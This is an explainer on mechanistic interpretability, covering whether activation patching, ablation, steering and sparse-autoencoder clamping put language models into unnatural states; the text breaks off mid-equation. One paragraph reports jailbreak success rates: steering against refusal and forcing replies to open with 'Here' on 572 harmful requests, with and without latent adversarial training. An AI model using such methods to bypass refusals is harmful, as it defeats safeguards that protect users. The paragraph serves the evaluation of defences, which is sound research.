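# Do Interventions on Activations Study a Different Model from the Deployed One?

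## Activation interventions and the claims they support

In an activation intervention, researchers change some of a neural network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input, and compare the output with the output without the change. These interventions are the standard causal test in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and steps. Researchers use them to find where a language model retrieves a fact, to check whether an internal signal represents a concept, and to change how a model behaves.

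A known weakness of activation interventions is that they can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would have produced, where it may behave differently than it does in use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that researchers usually assume the states an intervention creates are realistic for the model under study. Researchers often leave that assumption untested. How much it matters depends on what the experiment is supposed to prove.

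### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Most language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still often study, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from some token positions to others. The MLP then processes each position separately through many simple units called neurons.

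The blocks communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every block reads from this vector and adds its own result back, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier blocks have written. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly adapted, the update at layer $\ell$ is

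$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position after that layer and the two $\Delta$ terms are the blocks' contributions. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into next-token probabilities. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

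An activation, or internal state, is the set of numbers a network computes at a given layer and token position while processing an input. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input, but the network computes new activations for each input. The states that an unmodified model produces on real inputs are its natural states, and the distribution of these states is its natural distribution.

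### Four ways to change a state

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome". This prompt works for all four techniques. Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of the model produces "Rome".

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) write the model as a function of the prompt and the state at a chosen site. In a simplified version of their notation, $h(x)$ is the natural state at that site when the model reads prompt $x$, and $M(x, a)$ is the output when the site holds the value $a$. The unmodified model computes $M(x, h(x))$, while an intervention replaces $h(x)$ with another value $\hat{h}$ and computes $M(x, \hat{h})$. Techniques differ in how they construct $\hat{h}$.

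Activation patching takes the replacement from another run:

$$\hat{h} = h(x_{\text{source}})$$

A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the state at one layer and token position with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched state carried information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats the test at other layers and positions. The source prompt, whose activations are saved, determines what the test can detect. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes the language but keeps the landmark, so patching from it would show where the model handles language. This procedure replaces the whole state at a site, but researchers also patch only a single attention head, a neuron or a few directions of the state.

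Ablation removes a component's contribution. If $a(x)$ is what an attention head or MLP adds to the residual stream, the state just after that addition becomes

$$\hat{h} = h(x) - a(x) + r$$

where $r$ is zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on some other input. On the toy prompt, a researcher might ablate one attention head and see whether "Rome" loses probability. Heimersheim and Nanda regard the average as slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

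Steering adds a fixed vector $v$ at a chosen strength $\lambda$:

$$\hat{h} = h(x) + \lambda v$$

Researchers often compute $v$ as a difference of means. In this example, it would be the mean state over prompts about Paris landmarks minus the mean state over prompts about Rome landmarks. They usually add the vector at every token position, including those of generated tokens, so each shifted state also affects the states that follow.

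Feature clamping relies on a second, separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE rewrites a state as a sum of feature directions, $h(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + e(x)$, where $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is its direction and $e(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to capture. It has far more features than the state has entries, and its training favours solutions in which only a few are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name. Clamping holds feature $j$ at a chosen value $c$ whatever the input:

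$$\hat{h} = h(x) + \big(c - f_j(x)\big)\, d_j$$

A researcher could hold $c$ high for a feature representing Parisian landmarks while the model reads about the Colosseum. The best-known examples of this kind of intervention come from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts one in which the Anthropic team clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum value. When asked for the best way to reach a grocery store down the street, the model advised walking before the feature was clamped and walking across the bridge afterward.

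### The same function outside its usual domain

None of the four techniques changes the weights, so the function $M$ is the same in the lab and in deployment, and in that sense there is only one model. The deployed model only computes $M(x, h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the state its earlier layers derived from the prompt $x$. An intervention makes it compute $M(x, \hat{h})$, where $\hat{h}$ is a state those layers would not have produced from $x$. Calling the intervened network "a different model" means that researchers are observing the same function outside its usual domain.

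Training shapes a model's function only on the activations that training data produce. Li and Janson separate two effects of overwriting a component: deletion, in which later layers lose information about the prompt, and what they call spoofing, in which the replacement value brings in information of its own. If that information conflicts with what the rest of the network still carries, the later layers may treat the prompt in a way they never treated any training example. A drop in performance after ablation combines both effects, but only the part due to deletion measures what the component was contributing.

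An intervention has to disturb a model's normal operation to some degree to reveal anything about it. Grant and colleagues accept this and add that a researcher may want an unnatural state, for instance to check that a certain direction in activation space has no effect on the network. In their view, how harmful a departure from normal operation is depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support.

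Researchers had already met this difficulty when intervening on inputs. Feature-attribution methods score how much each word or pixel mattered to a prediction by deleting or masking it and measuring how the output changes. But a sentence with missing words is itself an unusual input. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), explanations made this way partly reflect the model's prior and its random initial weights. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) surveys remedies that include filling the gaps with generated content and retraining the model without the deleted features. Retraining does little to explain a deployed network, because it produces a model with different weights. Li and Janson point out a further complication with internal components, whose values often determine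 one another, so changing one and keeping the rest can easily create a contradiction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) raised the distribution concern about patching, offering tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt push the model out of distribution and suggesting that the resulting claims may be unreliable.

### Three meanings of "off-distribution"

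Researchers use "off-distribution" for at least three different conditions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A state is unreachable if no prompt produces it exactly. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it has a finite number of possible prompts, and the states they produce, its natural states, are isolated points in a continuous space. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under realistic assumptions about a model's architecture and training, a steered state almost surely matches none of these points. The result concerns only exact equality, and the proof does not use the size of the shift, so it applies to small shifts as well as large ones. The paper leaves open how close steered states come to natural ones.

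A state is distant if it lies far from natural states by some statistical measure, such as the distance to its nearest natural neighbour. Distance is a matter of degree, and it depends on the measure, the sample of prompts used to define "natural", and the comparison group. Grant and colleagues compare an intervened state with the natural states of the class it is supposed to imitate, so a patch meant to produce "Paris" has to resemble states from prompts whose answer is Paris. By that standard, they found that departures from natural states, which they call divergence, are common across several popular methods.

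The remaining condition is that the computation after the intervention leaves its usual range. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) record how active each later neuron gets in natural runs that end in a given answer. They can then test whether an intervention that yields the same answer depends on activity outside those ranges. For the toy prompt, the comparison would be with natural runs that end in "Paris".

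An intervention can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Very weak steering gives a state that is unreachable but not distant. A large shift along a direction that the later layers ignore gives a distant state but leaves the later computation unchanged. Whole-state patching can disrupt the later computation even though the patched state is natural. The state copied from the Louvre prompt is exactly one that the model produces on its own, but the other positions still contain information about the Colosseum. Later attention heads read from both, and the mixture may cause them to do something that neither prompt would.

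### Three claims from one result

Suppose a researcher steers the model with the Paris-minus-Rome vector on the prompt "The Colosseum is in", and at some strength the model answers "Paris". A paper could use this result to support any of three different claims.

The control claim is that a given change to the activations can control the output. Researchers establish this directly when they make the change and the output follows, whether or not the steered state is natural. The claim should specify the settings tested, however. When Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the effect was sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context, so success in one setting is weak evidence of control in another.

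The mechanism claim is that the network naturally uses the same direction and the same later steps to get from "The Louvre is in" to "Paris". The steering result is compatible with this claim, but it is equally compatible with a hidden pathway, in which the vector activates neurons that are inactive on both prompts and happen to raise the score of "Paris". Much interpretability work depends on inferring mechanisms from steering results. Ronge and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers label SAE features automatically from the text that activates them, then use steering to verify the labels.

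Even a perfectly natural state would not settle the mechanism claim, because a component can restore an answer without being needed for it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that fires if either A or B carries a signal. Patching A's value into a run that lacks the signal restores the answer, but corrupting A in an ordinary run changes nothing, since B still carries the signal. If C instead needs both A and B, patching either one alone has no effect, although the network uses both. A failed patch therefore does not necessarily mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, although this is a common reading and *PatchLens* (2026) passes it on to non-expert readers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves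 it, and the effect carries over to new examples. It lists off-distribution states among the main risks to the argument.

The prediction claim is that the unmodified model will behave as the steered model does. This is false on the toy prompt, because the unmodified model answers "Rome". A weaker version is that some ordinary wording would lead the unmodified model to place the Colosseum in Paris, but the steering result gives no reason to expect that either. Even if the mechanism claim is true and the model uses this direction to represent a landmark's city, ordinary questions about the Colosseum might never push the model towards Paris.

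For safety behaviour, this gap has practical consequences. Mishra and colleagues compared two ways of getting models to comply with 572 harmful requests: steering against refusal, and forcing the reply to begin with the word "Here". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering succeeded 99% of the time and the forced opening 93%. They then tested a version of the model trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, a method called latent adversarial training. Steering still succeeded 91% of the time, but the forced opening never worked. Its failure does not prove that no prompt would work. But because the steering results for the two models are similar, anyone relying on them would have missed the difference that matters to a user who can only type.

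## How patching produces unnatural states

Activation patching inserts only values that the model itself computed. When researchers replace the whole state at a site, patching is therefore less likely than steering or clamping to create an unnatural state there. But researchers often replace only part of a state, which combines values from two runs that the model may never produce together.

### Mixing two natural states

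Grant and colleagues prove the point with a state that has only two coordinates. Suppose the natural states for one class of inputs, such as prompts whose answer is "Paris", fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. A researcher picks a source state $c + u$ and a target state $c + v$ from the disc, then copies the source's first coordinate into the target. The patched state is

$$\hat{h} = (c_1 + u_1,\; c_2 + v_2)$$

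and its distance from the centre is $\sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}$. The distance is greatest when the source lies at the edge of the disc along the first axis, $u = (r, 0)$, and the target at the edge along the second, $v = (0, r)$. The patched state is then $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural state.

If natural states lie in a disc of radius 1 centred at (5, 5), patching the first coordinate of the source (6, 5) into the target (5, 6) gives (6, 6), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Pairs nearer the centre may produce a state inside the disc. For example, (5.5, 5) and (5, 5.5) combine to (5.5, 5.5), which is 0.71 from the centre. If natural states filled the disc evenly, about 9% of randomly chosen pairs would produce a state outside it.

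Grant and colleagues then work out which sets of natural states are safe, meaning that patching between two states in the set never produces a state outside it, whichever pair a researcher chooses and whichever coordinates they copy. A safe set must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately, because a series of patches can assemble any such combination one coordinate at a time. Among convex sets (those without gaps or dents), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes are safe, so a disc and a tilted box both fail. Some sets with gaps are also safe, such as the four corners of an upright square.

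In practice, the condition fails whenever coordinates are correlated. Suppose one coordinate of a state encodes a landmark's city and another its country. Natural states pair Rome with Italy and Paris with France. Copying only the city from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run pairs Paris with Italy, an unnatural combination of two ordinary values. Changing the axes does not remove the problem. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to patch, but the natural states would still have to form a box along those directions.

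The proof guarantees that if a researcher tries enough patches, some will produce states outside the natural set. How often this happens in a real model, and how far outside the set those states fall, are empirical questions.

### Divergence in three common methods

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three methods in the residual stream of two language models. In mean-difference patching, a researcher adds a difference-of-means vector, as in steering. They tested this on how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, and compared the shifted states with natural states from prompts where the order was actually swapped. In the SAE test, they replaced each state with its reconstruction without changing any features. The third method, Boundless DAS, is a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to patch.

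| Method | Model and layer | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over all layers | 100 contexts, 4 token positions |
| SAE reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 states |
| Boundless DAS | Alpaca (7 billion parameters), one layer | 1,000 states |

Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). It treats one set of states as piles of earth and the other as holes, and gives the least total work needed to move the earth into the holes:

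$$\mathrm{EMD}(H, \hat{H}) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_j \rVert_2$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the earth moved from natural state $h_i$ to intervened state $\hat{h}_j$. EMD can detect differences that a comparison of averages would miss. In one dimension, natural states at −1 and 1 have the same average as intervened states at −3 and 3, but the EMD between the two sets is 2.

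Two samples of natural states also have a nonzero EMD, because they contain different states. Grant and colleagues therefore used the EMD between natural samples as a baseline for the EMD between natural and intervened states. They also measured the L2 (straight-line) distance between each natural state and its intervened counterpart, along with several alternatives such as the distance to the nearest natural state.

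For all three methods, the EMD between intervened and natural states was above the baseline. Grant and colleagues show the EMD and L2 results only as bar charts, without values. Raw EMD values cannot be used to rank the methods, because EMD is in the units of the activations, whose scale differs between models and layers. For mean-difference patching, layer 10 had the lowest EMD of any layer, but Grant and colleagues note that EMD did not necessarily match how divergent the states looked when plotted.

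Mean-difference patching and Boundless DAS can both control a model's answers accurately while producing divergent states. These results do not show that the methods are invalid or that their conclusions are wrong. Whether the divergence is harmful depends partly on how the later layers process it.

### Why an SAE reconstruction is already an intervention

If a researcher passes an SAE's reconstruction on to the next layer, the state loses the SAE's error $e(x)$ and the model continues from

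$$\hat{h} = h(x) - e(x)$$

Replacing the original state with its reconstruction is an intervention even if the researcher changes no feature. The clamping formula in the previous section adds a change to the original state, so it keeps the reconstruction error. A researcher who instead edits a feature in the reconstruction and passes that on changes the feature and removes the error, and the output reflects both changes.

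Researchers usually measure the effect on the output as a rise in cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities falls by about 10%.

Benchmark scores can make the damage look smaller. SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, rates a reconstruction against zero ablation of the same state. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the formula for one of its scores:

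$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{SAE})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{zero})}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. A companion score applies the same scaling to cross-entropy loss. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so the denominator is large and high scores are easy to reach. Suppose the loss is 3 normally, 11 after zero ablation and 3.4 with the SAE. The score is 0.95, although the probability of the correct token has fallen by about a third.

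*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) compared SAE errors with random changes that follow the covariance of real activations, a better baseline than earlier tests had used. The errors of ordinary SAEs appeared to move the output about as much as these random changes did. The earlier tests on GPT-2 had suggested that SAE error moves the output several times as much as a random change of the same length. Much of that gap seems to come from the choice of random directions, many of which may barely affect the output.

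*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the same conclusion. The experiment moved a state step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the output changed most steeply. On average, this was step 41.1 for real activations, 41.5 for SAE reconstructions of real activations, and 52.5 for random targets. By this measure, reconstructions are much closer to real states than to random ones, though the model responded slightly less to them than to real states.

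The error is systematic, however, so it does not average out over many prompts. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs mostly reconstruct activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones, so the same distortion will recur in experiments on those contexts.

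Some of the error is avoidable. SAE training usually minimises the distance between the state and its reconstruction, without reference to the model's output. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) added a brief final phase, on 25 million tokens, that also penalises changes in the output. This closed 20–50% of the gap in loss. Several other corrections gave similar gains, but these did not add up when combined, which suggests that the corrections were fixing the same problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead removes the activations' direction of greatest variance before passing them to the SAE, and adds it back before passing the state to the model. This reduced the uncaptured share of the remaining variance in every model tested, by between 0.8% and 33.9%.

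A lower loss does not guarantee a more faithful reconstruction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that discards parts of the state that don't help predict the next token, and the model predicts better with the reconstruction than with its own state. But this reconstruction changes the model's output more than one from TopK, a standard type of SAE, with a KL divergence from the original output of 495 on the paper's scale against 109 for TopK. The paper describes this as sharper prediction, not corruption. That may be a fair defence of the SAE, but a researcher who wants to explain the deployed model needs to reproduce its mistakes too.

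### Interaction terms in patching estimates

Mixing two runs also affects the result of a patching experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. In denoising, a researcher copies a component's activation from a clean run into a corrupted run and checks whether the clean behaviour returns. In noising, the researcher copies the corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. The two methods can give very different results, even though both seem to measure what the component contributes.

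Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace the difference to an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. Let $m$ be what an attention head adds to the residual stream on the clean prompt, and $b$ everything else in the stream at that point, which bypasses the head. Let $m'$ and $b'$ be the same quantities on the corrupted prompt, and let $\Psi$ be the function that later layers compute from the sum. The two effects are

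$$\text{denoising} = \Psi(b' + m) - \Psi(b' + m')$$

$$\text{noising} = \Psi(b + m) - \Psi(b + m')$$

The model produces $b + m$ and $b' + m'$ on its own. The sums $b' + m$ and $b + m'$ are mixtures, like the point (6, 6) in the disc example.

A second-order expansion shows how the two effects come apart. Write $\delta_M = m - m'$ for the change in the head and $\delta_B = b - b'$ for the change in the bypass. Let $g$ be the gradient of $\Psi$ at the corrupted state and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how $\Psi$ curves. To second order,

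$$\text{denoising} \approx g^\top \delta_M + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta_M^\top H\, \delta_M$$

$$\text{noising} \approx g^\top \delta_M + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta_M^\top H\, \delta_M + \delta_M^\top H\, \delta_B$$

The extra term, $\delta_M^\top H\, \delta_B$, is the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this form is exact if $H$ is the average curvature over the parallelogram whose corners are the four sums. The interaction is therefore at most the length of $\delta_M$ times the length of $\delta_B$ times the greatest curvature in that region. It is zero if the head or the bypass does not change between prompts, or if the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant) in that region.

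In a one-dimensional example with $\Psi(z) = z^2$ and a corrupted state of 0, suppose the head adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. Denoising gives $1^2 - 0^2 = 1$, while noising gives $3^2 - 2^2 = 5$, so the interaction is 4. If the head adds 2 instead, the interaction doubles to 8.

The same roughly linear growth appeared in GPT-2 small when six attention heads were each moved gradually from their clean to their corrupted values. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". The corrupted prompts used three different names, so no name appeared twice. For one head that copies the correct name to the output, denoising had an effect of +2.575 on the score gap between the right and wrong names. The interaction was −2.281, which left a noising effect of +0.294. This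 head ranks first of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising.

The disagreement depends heavily on how different the two prompts are. On a task where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural, the correlation between the two rankings of heads was 0.996. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corruption only swapped the names and 0.509 when it introduced new ones. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 with new names.

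Similar prompts reduce the interaction, but they can hide part of the mechanism. Some IOI heads detect that a name occurs twice. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so patching these heads changes little. Denoising misses most of them even with new names, because restoring one has little effect in a run where no name repeats. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the interaction as evidence about how components depend on one another, instead of trying to eliminate it.

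Benchmarks for circuit-finding methods may understate the problem. Some use transformers that Tracr compiles from simple programs, so their mechanisms are known. One study found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such models. Each compiled operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of different components are mostly additive.

Components patched together also interact. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with corrupted values lowered the IOI score gap by 3.68, less than patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit did. Patching the remaining heads reduced the gap by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but increased it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched.

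Patching one site at a time is a poor way to discover such dependencies. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers a component A that feeds a component B. Patching A makes B recompute to match, while patching B leaves A at its clean value. Neither experiment covers the case where A has changed and B holds a value that does not follow from it, so two explanations that differ only in that case will fit the data about equally well. In 171 of 185 runs across three models, patching both sites together made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square. Joint patching gains this sensitivity by setting A and B to combinations that the network's own connection would not produce.

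Some patching results do carry over. Kadu and colleagues tested one connection in the IOI circuit by changing an upstream head and measuring whether the effect of a name-copying head also changed. In the median run, that effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts met the size criteria they had set in advance. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because those interactions reflect a change in everything outside the head at once, while Kadu and colleagues changed a single upstream head.

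## How ablation changes the rest of the network

Researchers ablate a component to learn how much a model depends on it, but the resulting score also reflects how later layers respond to the ablation. Those layers still receive whatever value the researcher puts in the component's place, and their response often partly restores the output.

### What replaces the component

Ablation replaces a component's contribution with a value $r$. Li and Janson compare the common choices of $r$ and propose another, optimal ablation.

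| Ablation | Replacement | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing, not even the part of the contribution that is the same on every prompt |
| Mean | The component's average over a dataset | The constant part, but possibly a value the component never takes |
| Resample | Its value on a random other prompt | A natural value that may conflict with the current prompt |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt with the key detail changed | A natural value that fits most of the current prompt |
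| Optimal | The constant that least disturbs the model's predictions | A fitted value, natural or not |

These choices can give different results. For example, suppose head P adds 5 on every prompt, while head Q adds 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. Importance is the mean squared change in the output after ablation.

| Head and output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
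| P, when the output is P + Q | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, when the output is P + Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q, when the output is P + Q² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

P matters far more than Q when measured by zero ablation, but not at all when measured by mean ablation. The model relies on P's constant value of 5, but P carries no information about the prompt. In the last row, a later layer squares Q's value, so the natural output is 6 on every prompt. Mean ablation sets Q to 0, a value it never naturally takes, and the output falls to 5. This makes Q look important, even though switching it between its two natural values doesn't change the output.

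Ablation methods give very different results in real models too. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss from the other three to spoofing, the effect of information in the replacement value. The methods also ranked the components differently. The correlation with the ranking from counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

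Optimal ablation also has a limitation. It fits the constant to minimise damage to the output, not how far the network's internal state diverges from normal, so the constant need not resemble anything the component produces.

Counterfactual ablation disrupts the model little only when the matched prompt is neutral. Li and Janson used matched prompts with unrelated names. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead gave neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct their values from an alternative input, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer. This reduced accuracy more than zero or mean ablation did.

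The choice of ablation method sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose worked examples add one to every sum, which leads the model to do the same. Ablating a set of attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition on 100% of prompts, whether by zero ablation, mean ablation or ablation with a separate replacement for each prompt.

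### Noise and matched tokens

Denoising starts from a corrupted prompt and restores clean activations one component at a time. Researchers can corrupt the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of key tokens, such as the name of a landmark, or by swapping in a matched token, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Noise produces token vectors that the model never saw in training, while the swap produces an ordinary prompt.

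In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting prompts with noise to replacing tokens with matched ones. When they restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise. This peak was two to five times as high as with matched tokens, where it barely stood out.

Their IOI experiments on GPT-2 small suggest a reason. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise split the attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that direct the name-copying heads' attention. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the gap between the right and wrong names recovered to 1.04 after a swap and 0.49 after noise. They recommend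 matched tokens where possible, but they do not call the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, matched tokens gave a sharper peak than noise did.

Later work shows that noise can also understate an effect. When Li and Janson replaced the subject's token vectors with a fitted constant instead of adding noise, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. The highest recovery under noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0% under noise but 1.7% with the constant. Because noise had exaggerated some effects and understated others, no single correction factor would fix older results.

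### How later components compensate

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream, with every other component held at its natural value. Its total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets later layers respond. One might expect ablation to lower the logit by at least the direct effect, since it can also disrupt later layers.

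McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers often partly compensate for an ablated layer. They ablated layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and which earlier researchers had suspected of causing this compensation.

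Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several model families, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

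Backup heads, one of several mechanisms involved, take over part of an ablated head's work. In GPT-2 small, one backup head attends to the correct name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task even without ablation, but contributes little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that this head's direct contribution to the gap between the two names' scores rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the main name-copying heads were removed.

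Layer normalisation can produce self-repair even if no later component changes what it writes. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. Ablation usually shortens the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains is amplified. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

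If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, in many layers, rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

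MLP neurons can also compensate for the removal of a head by cancelling less. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible differ between prompts, which makes them hard to identify in advance.

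### Compensation in newer and larger models

Rushing and Nanda warned that some self-repair might be a side effect of pushing the model off-distribution. More recent work suggests that much self-repair comes from processes that also occur in ordinary runs.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned. The models judged pairs of statements that differed in one detail, one true and one false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons gradually between their values on the two statements. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ a neuron keeps its natural value, at 0 it sits midway, and at −1 it takes its value from the other statement. The contribution of a later unit $r$ followed a straight line:

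$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the dose. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the unit counteracts the signal from the ablated neurons, even in an unmodified run. As that signal weakens, the unit counteracts it less, which looks like repair. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the doses in between, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat and then rise.

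On this account, the network's later layers apply the same rule to a smaller input after ablation, rather than reorganising. Most of the evidence comes from true-or-false judgements and from units chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed the law, all with negative slopes. The linear relationship holds only between the two natural values. Zero and mean ablation do not control the dose, which varies from prompt to prompt.

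In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that, on ordinary text, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. This occurred in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution entirely, the next layer could instead write in the missing direction. They caution that such extreme changes create states that do not occur in normal use. The cancellation was absent in GPT-2, so findings about compensation in GPT-2 may not apply well to newer models.

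The amount of compensation also depends on size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured it on IOI with an exact accounting:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

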